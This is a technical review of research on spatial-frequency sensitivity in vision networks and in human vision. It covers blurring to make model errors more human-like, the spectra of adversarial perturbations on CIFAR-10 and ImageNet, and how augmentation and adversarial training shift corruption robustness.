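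### Seeing and using in the brain

The 2026 study by Subramanian and colleagues also shows the difference between detecting a pattern and using it. Ten people in a brain scanner viewed noise, photographs, and photographs with added noise. The researchers measured activity from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the ventral temporal cortex, which responds to faces, bodies and places.

The range of noise frequencies that produced a response widened from about 2 octaves in V1 to about 5 in the ventral temporal cortex. The researchers also used a simple classifier to identify the photograph a person was viewing from the pattern of brain activity. In every area, the noise that disrupted this classifier stayed within a band about 2 octaves wide. So in the later areas, many noise frequencies changed brain activity without preventing the classifier from identifying the photograph.

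The participants were watching a dot for colour changes, not trying to recognise anything. The classifier only had to tell apart ten photographs, one from each of ten categories, so it identified individual pictures rather than kinds of object. The experiment shows that the early visual system could set the width of the human channel, but not that people recognise objects by reading out activity as the classifier did.

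### Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether a network's channel predicts two other ways the network differs from people. One is shape bias, which researchers measure with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the proportion of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People average about 96%, while many convolutional networks mostly follow the texture.

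Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. This is a fairly strong relationship for such simple measurements, but the networks also differed in design and training data, and those differences could affect both the channel and the shape bias.

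To test adversarial robustness, the researchers attacked the networks by projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. Across all the networks, channel width did not predict accuracy under attack. Among adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance, but unexpectedly, the networks with wider channels were more robust. Adversarial training widened the channel, moving it further from the human one.

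The 66% comes from only ten networks, one for each training strength, including zero. With ten networks, three unrelated predictors would explain a third of the variance on average. Width and peak sensitivity each remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which makes pure chance less likely. Under a more common attack, limited to 4/255, width no longer correlated significantly with robustness in this group. The researchers think this attack was so weak that even mild adversarial training protected against it.

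The widening is also not steady. According to the published fits, the channel was 4.5 octaves wide without adversarial training, 3.9 with a training limit of 0.03, and 4.9 with a limit of 0.1. Some of the increase may come from lower accuracy. If a network barely exceeds 50% accuracy without noise, faint noise in any band will push it below the threshold and make its channel look wide. An analysis that adjusted for each network's starting accuracy gave similar channels for the networks the researchers tried. But the paper also lists the network with the widest reported channel, 5.98 octaves, among those too inaccurate to test.

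Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's frequency channel might make it more robust. Their evidence gives limited support for this, because adversarially trained networks with wider channels tend to be more robust.

### Blurring makes a model's mistakes more human

If networks use detail that people do not, removing that detail might make the two behave more alike. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blurring the test images without retraining the models. The images came from the model-vs-human benchmark, which has 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. People had seen each unblurred picture for 200 milliseconds before choosing one of 16 categories.

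Their main measure was error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses to test whether two observers get the same images wrong. Two observers who are both right most of the time will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here p_obs is the proportion of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 72% of images. By chance alone, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 60%. If the actual figure is 75%, κ is 0.38. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that they make errors on exactly the same images.

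| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Same model, images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Same model, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Same model, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Blurring with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels brought the CLIP model to the human level on shape bias and accuracy and closed more than half of its gap in error consistency. Most other models also improved. Removing coarse structure instead greatly reduced accuracy and gave low error consistency.

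The change in κ sounds larger than the change in behaviour. If the overall accuracies applied to one large test, the model and a person would both be right or both be wrong on about 75% of images, up from about 73%. Much of the increase in κ would come from the model's lower accuracy, which reduces the agreement expected by chance. This estimate is rough because the benchmark calculates κ separately for each condition and then averages the results. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a model that was always right could not share people's mistakes.

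Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it imitates human contrast sensitivity. When they filtered the images with a human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) calculated for 200-millisecond viewing, error consistency reached 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. This is their best evidence, because the filter's shape came from measurements of people, not from the benchmark. But because of contrast constancy, the CSF is a poor guide to how people see the clearly visible detail in these pictures. The filter may instead help by removing detail that people do not use in a brief glance, even if they can see it.

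The best blur is hard to reconcile with a human channel at 28 to 56 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, it halves the strength of waves at about 17 cycles and leaves only 2% of it at 40 cycles, so it nearly erases the band people supposedly rely on most. It fits the revised estimate of 14 to 19 cycles much better. Viewing time may also explain part of the difference, since people in the 2023 masking experiment could look for as long as they liked.

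### Generative training or low resolution?

Before Wolff and colleagues' study, the text-to-image model Imagen had the highest published error consistency with people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned it into a classifier in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023). They added noise to a test picture, had the model reconstruct it once for each possible label, and chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. The classifier had a shape bias of 99%, which raised the possibility that learning to generate images could make a model recognize them more as people do.

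Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used in training mattered, because it hides fine texture more than coarse shape. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on images with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too. But with noisy test images, its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18. So a model can follow shape more often without making mistakes more like people's. Shape bias is easy to misread because it ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture.

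Wolff and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the version of Imagen in that study took images only 64 pixels wide and so never received the finer detail. Shrinking the CLIP model's images to the same size raised its error consistency to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31, without any generative training. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with blurred images alone.

Low resolution is a good explanation for Imagen's error consistency, because the other two generative models that Jaini and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion and Parti, took larger images and scored only 0.26 and 0.23, below the unblurred CLIP model. But low resolution cannot fully explain shape bias, because those two models still scored 93% and 92% on that measure. Generative training, the training data or the text encoder may all contribute, and no experiment has varied them one at a time in these models.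 *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses both measures to test how the balance between generative and ordinary classification training affects the features a model learns.

Imagen is much worse than people at recognising pictures after a high-pass filter has removed their coarse structure. People can evidently use fine detail when they have nothing else, even though they follow shape over texture when the two conflict.

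### Limits of the blurring result

People saw the benchmark pictures for only 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern interrupted further processing. Human vision favours coarser patterns at such short exposures, so a different filter might work best for people who look for longer. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing because people would then make too few mistakes, and less systematic ones, for error consistency to be informative.

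The learned filter's score of 0.38 may partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark's images. The filter had 12,544 adjustable values, and the researchers trained it on all of the nearly 12,000 images without holding any back for testing, though they limited overfitting by forcing the filter to be smooth and sparse. The finding that it mostly kept low frequencies is more convincing because ordinary blurring worked almost as well.

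Wolff and colleagues also did not run adversarial attacks. Making the same mistakes as people on sketches and noisy photographs does not protect a model from a perturbation designed to fool it. Shao and colleagues found that training networks to favour the 28-to-56-cycle band did not make them more robust.

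## Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

Premise 4, that adversarial perturbations lie at high frequencies, can mean that they usually do, that they must, or that they succeed because they do. Measuring the spectra of ordinary attacks tests the first claim. Testing the second requires restricting attacks to low frequencies. The third is the hardest to test because it requires attacks that differ in frequency and little else.

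### The spectra of ordinary attacks

Most of the evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency comes from CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues attacked a normally trained network with projected gradient descent (PGD), kept the perturbations that caused errors, and averaged the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient across them. The perturbations had far more of their content at high frequencies than photographs do.

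Early defences seemed to confirm that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested ImageNet classifiers that compressed each picture as a JPEG or reduced its colour depth before labelling it. They used the boundary attack, which relies only on the predicted label and gradually shrinks a large random perturbation. In its ordinary form, the attack made no progress against either defence. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that successes like this entrenched the mistaken assumption that perturbations people cannot see must be high-frequency. They add that most of the experiments used only CIFAR-10.

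Yin and colleagues describe the spectrum of their CIFAR-10 perturbations as "uniformly distributed" across frequencies, and also as high-frequency relative to natural images. Both descriptions are true because a uniform spectrum, like that of white noise, has much more of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does. In a 32×32-pixel image, about 80% of the energy in a uniform spectrum lies above 8 cycles per image, compared with about 28% of the variance of a photograph with a 1/f² spectrum.

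Other measurements exaggerate the high frequencies in perturbations. Chen and colleagues took the ratio between the spectra of clean and adversarial images, which, as explained earlier, makes almost any perturbation look high-frequency. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. It uses wavelet packets, which repeatedly split an image into coarser and finer parts, to measure how similar the clean and adversarial images are in each part. The similarity was 0.9996 in the coarsest band and 0.65 in the least similar one. But a perturbation of equal strength in every band would also reduce the similarity most in the bands where the photograph is faintest. The paper's abstract places the perturbations in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, while its conclusion places them in the low-frequency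 components of high-frequency bands.

In a second, more informative experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues confined a black-box attack to one frequency band at a time. Such an attack can query the model but not see its weights. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 95.5% of images when confined to the coarsest band, but on only 63.7% and 82.2% when confined to the two bands where ordinary attacks had reduced the similarity most. The bands where ordinary attacks reduce similarity most therefore need not be the best ones to attack.

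A perturbation's spectrum also depends on the dataset, the network and the attack method. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that PGD perturbations for an ordinary vision transformer on ImageNet were less high-frequency than those for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, though they were strong at middle frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that alters an image's compressed representation inside a generative model and then decodes it. Its perturbations were concentrated near zero frequency, while those from attacks that changed pixels directly had more high-frequency content. It is therefore fair to say that pixel attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually produce perturbations that are high-frequency compared with photographs.

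### Attacks confined to low frequencies

Guo and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs high frequencies. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To restrict the attack, they used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that describes an image with cosine waves only. At each step they dropped the gradient's high-frequency DCT coefficients, so the perturbation could contain only coarse waves.

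| Finest wave allowed in each direction (cycles per image) | Share of coefficients | Success rate | Root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (no restriction) | 100% | 100% | 1.3 |
| 14 | 1.6% | 100% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 3.5 | 0.1% | 56.0% | 3.2 |

(The first and last columns are conversions from the published DCT cutoffs and mean squared errors.)

Even when the perturbation contained no wave finer than 14 cycles, the attack succeeded on every image and changed the typical pixel by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. Adversarial perturbations therefore do not have to be high-frequency. Guo and colleagues call all these perturbations imperceptible, but they did not test whether people could see them. On plain grey, a change of 2.1 steps has a luminance contrast of about 3.6%, ten times the lowest threshold for a grating measured the same way, so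 people might see it there. It would be harder to see in a busy photograph.

The table also gives a rough estimate of where the network is sensitive. If its scores change linearly over such small distances, the smallest successful perturbation δ depends on the gradient g of those scores, and on the part of it, g_S, that lies in the allowed band S:

$$\frac{\lVert\delta_S\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g_S\rVert^2}$$

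Confining the attack to waves of up to 14 cycles multiplied the squared error by 2.5. Those waves would then hold about 40% of the gradient's power, though they are only 1.6% of the coefficients. An unrestricted attacker would put the other 60% of the perturbation's energy into finer waves. White noise has 98% of its energy in those finer waves, and a photograph with a 1/f² spectrum has about 43%. By this estimate, perturbations for this network are only moderately finer-grained than the photographs.

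The same estimate explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. The optimised attack worked best without restrictions, but random noise of a given size did the most damage when confined to about 14 cycles and the least when spread over all frequencies. Noise spread over all frequencies has most of its energy in fine waves that hardly affect the network, whereas an optimised attack can concentrate on the few waves that do.

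Low-frequency noise also made the black-box attacks more efficient. It cut the boundary attack's median query count from 4,020 to 1,128 for finding a sufficiently small perturbation. With this noise, the attack got past the JPEG and colour-depth defences even though the attacker did not know which one the classifier used. The defences had worked only because the earlier attack used fine perturbations.

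Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks do well only because they have fewer directions to search. They confined attacks on ImageNet models to the lowest, middle, highest or randomly chosen DCT coefficients, with the same number in each set. The low-frequency attacks always did best, against both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network.

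Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less successful against the ordinary network but more successful against defended networks, which were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The image processing used by the winning defence in a 2017 competition gave no extra protection against these perturbations.

In the main setting, "low" frequencies went up to 64 cycles per image, because the attack kept 128 of 299 coefficients in each direction. That range includes the whole band from 28 to 56 cycles that people relied on in the first masking study of photographs. Sharma and colleagues also tried stricter cutoffs, down to 16 cycles. For attacks that only had to cause an error, they limited the perturbation size to 16/255. They found the low-frequency perturbations fairly visible at that size, so the experiments are better evidence about networks than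 about changes people do not notice.

On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. Against an adversarially trained network, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the attack's success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 37.0% with waves of up to 4 cycles and 26.5% with waves of up to 2. The last figure is still about double the network's normal error rate of 12.9%, so the network is vulnerable to some perturbations at the very lowest frequencies.

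Recent results for models that combine images and text are mixed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that PGD with a limit of 8/255 succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when confined to low frequencies and on 82% when confined to high ones. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) makes the best recent case for premise 4, finding that CLIP's gradients were concentrated at middle and high frequencies and that low-frequency attacks were inefficient. The two findings are compatible, because an inefficient attack can still succeed if its size limit is large enough, and 8/255 may have been large enough to hide a difference between the two kinds of attack.

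### Single waves that mislead models

An attacker does not need a complicated pattern. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato added one Fourier wave to every image and counted how often the predicted label changed. For ImageNet, they used the same wave on four networks.

| Perturbation | Labels changed at a limit of 10/255 | Labels changed at a limit of 20/255 |
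|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8–12% | 15–20% |
| The same wave for every image and network | 35–50% | 62–76% |

The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to waves in the middle of the spectrum and relatively robust to the highest-frequency ones. Tsuzuku and Sato also examined perturbations that earlier researchers had optimised to fool networks on many ImageNet images at once, and found that these had similar spectra. On smaller datasets, perturbations from a single-step gradient attack were concentrated at the frequencies where single waves had been most effective. Tsuzuku and Sato concluded that the high-frequency nature of adversarial perturbations is a myth.

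The effect varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the most effective wave for each network changed 51–82% of labels at 10/255, but on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, three of the four networks were almost unaffected even at 30/255. Networks without convolutions mostly lacked such sensitive frequencies, so the sensitivity probably depends partly on the architecture.

Yin and colleagues got even larger effects on ImageNet with stronger waves. Some waves with a norm of 24 cut accuracy to below 10%, and some with a norm of 15.7 cut it to below 30%. Their map for the weaker waves covers only frequencies of up to 31 cycles in each direction, less than a third of the Nyquist frequency, so the drop in accuracy did not require fine detail. But people can easily see these waves, since a norm of 24 gives stripes with a contrast of 30% on mid-grey, by the earlier heat map calculation. Even the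 10/255 waves have a contrast of about 8% in pixel values. Single waves show that networks are vulnerable well below the highest frequencies, but they are weak evidence about imperceptible attacks.

### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different answers

Maiya and colleagues argue that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset and is neither high-frequency nor low-frequency in general. They measured how strongly a ResNet-18's top score responded to each frequency in a PGD perturbation. The largest responses were at high frequencies for CIFAR-10, and at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The pattern was similar for another architecture, VGG-16, and for L2 attacks.

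They then attacked one frequency, or one band, at a time. Their version of PGD takes the DCT D of the loss gradient, uses a mask M to delete every coefficient outside the chosen set, and transforms the rest back before each step of size α:

$$\delta_f=\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(D^{-1}\big(D(\nabla_x L)\odot M\big)\right)$$

The sign operation leaks some energy into other frequencies. Higher-frequency attacks succeeded more often against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but lower-frequency attacks worked better against an adversarially trained one. This reversal did not occur on the two larger datasets, where adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies.

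Another experiment tested which frequencies the networks needed for learning. Maiya and colleagues divided the frequencies into four bands, randomly deleted part of one band from the training images, and tested the networks on unaltered images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

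This fits their argument, but the three losses are hard to compare. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so losing the same information would probably reduce accuracy more on ImageNet. The test also measures what a network can learn without a frequency band, but an attacker may find weaknesses even in a band that contributes little to accuracy.

The frequency bands may also not be comparable between datasets. Maiya and colleagues number frequencies from 0 to 63, in the order that JPEG uses for blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If their transform also works block by block, the lowest band (0 to 15) reaches about 8 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 but about 56 on a 224-pixel photograph. Some of what counts as "low" on ImageNet would then be quite fine detail.

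Image size does not seem to explain the whole difference. Sharma and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 images are too small to contain a rich range of frequencies. Maiya and colleagues tested this by training networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, and report that the pattern persisted. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* similarly reported in the same year that training under the same frequency constraint gave adversarial accuracies that differed by up to 41 percentage points between datasets.

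### Adversarial training at chosen frequencies

If attacks had to be high-frequency, training a network against high-frequency attacks would be enough to protect it. Maiya and colleagues tested something close to this by training 64 networks for each dataset, each against attacks at a single frequency, and then attacking every network at every frequency. Each network resisted attacks at the frequency it had trained on. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training at low frequencies protected against a narrower range.

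They also mixed the two halves of the spectrum in varying proportions:

$$\delta=\lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\text{high}})$$

Here g_low and g_high are the low- and high-frequency parts of the gradient, and λ sets the weight of the low part. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, more weight on low frequencies made the networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose and then fell steeply. It also fell steeply on ImageNet when λ reached 0.9, which Maiya and colleagues attribute to neglecting the middle frequencies.

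A related test divided the perturbation unequally among four frequency bands. Networks trained with most of the perturbation at low frequencies behaved most like networks with standard adversarial training. Favouring high frequencies gave better accuracy on unaltered images, except on CIFAR-10. So on ImageNet, training against mostly high-frequency attacks leaves out many of the perturbations a robust network has to withstand.

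### Which part of a perturbation does the damage

Even if low-frequency attacks are possible, ordinary attacks might still succeed because of their high-frequency components. Chen and colleagues tested this by low-pass filtering adversarial examples after they had been generated. When only coarse structure remained, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified clean and adversarial images about equally well. As the filters let through finer detail, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero.

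Vision transformers, by contrast, were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. Resizing may explain some of this difference. Transformers such as ViT-B/16 usually take 224-pixel images, and enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture to that size moves all its original content into the lowest seventh of the frequency range.

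They also swapped frequencies between clean and adversarial versions of the same picture, which avoids the unfamiliar look of filtered images. One set of hybrids combined the coarse structure of the adversarial version with the fine detail of the clean one, and the other set did the reverse. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial image caused most of the attack's effect on an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The swapping experiment covered only those two networks, both on CIFAR-10, so the comparison with transformers is based on filtering alone.

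The swap shows that ordinary attacks on this network work mainly through their finer part. But if the perturbation's spectrum is roughly uniform, as Yin and colleagues found for another CIFAR-10 network, the finer part contains most of the energy, so it could do most of the damage even if the network were equally sensitive to every wave. A fairer test would give the coarse and fine parts the same energy before swapping them.

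High frequency is also not enough to make a perturbation effective. White noise is as fine-grained as the average CIFAR-10 attack, yet random noise rarely changes a label at the usual limits on perturbation size. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* used noisy images as a control and found that low-pass filtering hardly changed CLIP's internal representations of clean or noisy images but abruptly changed those of adversarial ones. The adversarial signal in CLIP therefore depends on middle and high frequencies, but the particular pattern at those frequencies, not just their presence, misleads the model.

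The comparison by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of frequency, because each attack had the same number of coefficients and the same limit on pixel changes. Low-frequency attacks were more effective than high-frequency ones even on the ordinary ImageNet network, so high frequency cannot be why attacks succeed, at least on that network.

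## How augmentation and adversarial training shift frequency sensitivity

Training partly determines the frequencies at which a network is easiest to mislead. In data augmentation, researchers train a network on altered copies of images, such as rotated or noisy ones, so that it learns to give them the same labels as the originals. Adversarial training is a special case in which researchers create the alterations by attacking the network being trained.

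Augmentation and adversarial training can both make a network more robust to some common corruptions and less robust to others. Ford and colleagues found in 2019 that training on random noise or on adversarial examples made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of the corruptions could explain this.

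### Which frequencies each corruption changes

They used CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. For each corruption C, they subtracted the clean image X from the corrupted image C(X) and averaged the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient of the difference over many images. The changes made by noise were high-frequency compared with photographs. So were those made by many kinds of blur, because blurring removes fine detail. Fog and lowered contrast mainly changed low frequencies.

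For lowered contrast, this follows from the definition. Reducing an image's contrast to a fraction c moves every pixel towards the mean X̄, so

$$C(X)-X=-(1-c)(X-\bar X)$$

The corruption weakens every frequency component of the image by the same proportion. Subtracting the original from the corrupted image therefore leaves a faint negative of the original, with the same distribution of energy across frequencies. This difference is mostly low-frequency because photographs are.

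### Gains on noise and losses on fog

Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) and one trained adversarially. Their heat maps show each network's errors when a single wave is added to the images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. Noise training had the same effect on ImageNet.

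The researchers also added noise of a fixed size in one band at a time. When the noise contained only waves of up to one cycle in each direction, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. It did far worse than they did with high-frequency noise. The noise changed a typical pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, so it would be obvious to a person.

The table shows some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five levels of corruption severity. Shot noise is the graininess of photographs taken in low light, and AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations such as rotations and colour changes.

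| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

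Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 points but lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on contrast, a trade-off expected from the spectra of these corruptions.

The adversarially trained network fits the prediction less well. Much of its apparent weakness comes from being 9 points less accurate than the ordinary network even on clean images. When the contrast was lowered, its accuracy fell 10 points from its own clean level, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. Only its 15-point drop on fog, compared with 6 for the ordinary network, clearly points to a new weakness at low frequencies.

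Yin and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks with a filter applied to their inputs. A low-pass filter raised accuracy on glass blur from 42% to 60% but lowered it on fog from 57% to 40%. The mild high-pass filter described earlier raised accuracy on fog to 65% and lowered it on shot noise from 43% to 38%. This is good evidence that frequency matters, because the filters changed the available frequencies directly. On CIFAR-10, however, a high-pass filter reduced accuracy on every corruption, including fog.

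### Mean corruption error

Researchers often summarise such results as a mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model f with a reference model f₀. If E_{k,s} is the error rate on corruption k at severity s, and there are K corruptions, then

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{100}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Scores are relative to the ordinary network, which is set at 100, and lower is better. The network trained with AutoAugment scored 64, the one trained with Gaussian noise 98, and the adversarially trained one 108.

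Adversarial training therefore looks worse than ordinary training by this measure, even though it raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%. This is because mCE averages ratios of error rates, and the ordinary network made so few errors on fog and brightness that the adversarially trained network's error rates there were more than 2.5 times as high. Without those two corruptions, the adversarially trained network's score would be about 84. Its accuracy was almost the same on brightened images as on clean ones, so its brightness ratio reflects lower accuracy on clean images rather than a particular sensitivity to brightness.

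The same problem affects newer benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on 49 corruptions, found that models with high accuracy on clean images tended to have a low mCE. The models ranked differently when compared by how much each one declined under corruption.

AutoAugment's score of 64 is still impressive because its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean images, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, since the test includes those corruptions. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, so augmentation can improve accuracy on noise without reducing it on fog. In the heat maps, the network trained with AutoAugment was still less robust than the ordinary network at some frequencies.

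### Why noise with the spectrum of fog does not protect against fog

Training on noise with the same average spectrum as a corruption can make a network less accurate on that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained on "fog noise", in which each wave had a random strength whose typical size matched that wave's strength in the fog corruption, and accuracy on fog got worse. This suggests that a corruption's effect depends on more than its spectrum.

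| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

Heat maps showed that the new network had become more robust to low-frequency waves. Maiya and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training at low frequencies protects against low-frequency attacks. Networks can therefore learn to resist added coarse patterns, but that resistance did not extend to fog.

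Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. This explains why training on low-frequency noise might hurt performance. Another explanation is that the average spectrum leaves out how a corruption relates to the image. Fog lowers contrast, so part of the change it makes is a faint negative of the image, whereas fog noise is unrelated to the image.

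The difference matters for what the network should learn. Suppose a wave has strength x in the clean image. Lowering the contrast turns x into cx, and the right correction is to multiply by 1/c. Independent noise with the same spectrum as the contrast change instead turns x into x + n, where the variance of n is (1 − c)² times that of x. The best linear estimate of x then multiplies the noisy value by

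$$\frac{1}{1+(1-c)^2}$$

For c = 0.25, the first correction multiplies the wave by 4 and the second by 0.64. Training on the noise would therefore make a network weaken patterns that should be amplified in low-contrast images. No experiment has isolated this effect in the fog-noise network, but it could also help explain why Gaussian noise training hurt performance on contrast so much.

Training on nearly all the other corruptions, including lowered contrast, did not help much with fog either, raising accuracy from 90.0% to 90.6%. The same approach raised accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 85%. There was less room for improvement on fog, but similarity between corruptions is evidently a poor guide to how much training on one will help with another.

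### AugMix and Fourier waves

The success of AutoAugment suggested training on more varied changes. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) applies one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of brightness levels, to each of three copies of an image. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the average with the original. A penalty discourages the network from giving different predictions for the original and two such mixtures. The method excludes noise, blur and other operations that resemble the test corruptions.

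Averaged over four networks, AugMix cut the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, while adversarial training cut it only to 27.2% and AutoAugment to 26.0%. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, AutoAugment's error rate was about 14%. Hendrycks and colleagues used different networks and removed more of AutoAugment's operations, including changes to colour and sharpness. Some of AutoAugment's earlier success may have come from operations that resembled the test corruptions.

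*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) reports some evidence against that explanation. Adding brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness changes to AugMix left its error rate on CIFAR-10-C at 10.9%, while adding single Fourier waves instead reduced it to 9.9%. The researchers drew the frequencies uniformly, because choosing waves at random from the whole coefficient grid would favour high-frequency ones.

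The effect on errors caused by single waves was much larger. The table gives average error rates over all the waves, with the error rate for the most damaging wave in brackets.

| Norm of the added wave | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% (83%) | 12% (38%) | 6% (8%) |
| 2 | 46% (88%) | 28% (83%) | 9% (15%) |
| 4 | 68% (90%) | 53% (90%) | 19% (44%) |

Training had not included waves with a norm above 2 or the phase used in the test, so the network had learned more than the exact training patterns. Still, the large improvement on waves came with only a one-point improvement on corruptions. On the most severe CIFAR-100-C images, training with waves helped most with noise and digital corruptions, but accuracy fell on images with lowered contrast or impulse noise (scattered pixels replaced with extreme values).

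The training waves covered all frequencies, so a gap at low frequencies cannot easily explain the loss on contrast. This loss fits the idea that learning to disregard added patterns makes weak patterns in the image harder to use. Soklaski and colleagues asked whether robustness to waves at certain frequencies reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those frequencies. In the fog-noise experiment, robustness to the waves clearly did not predict robustness to the corruption.

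In *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) extended the approach to ImageNet. They added a wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel. The network learned from both altered and ordinary images, but its normalisation layers, which rescale internal values, kept separate statistics for the two.

With a ResNet-50, this raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption test, from 39.2% to 46.2%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 75.6% to 76.5%. Combining the waves with PRIME, a method that applies random image transformations, raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 49.2% to 53.9%. Heat maps showed the clearest improvement at middle and high frequencies.

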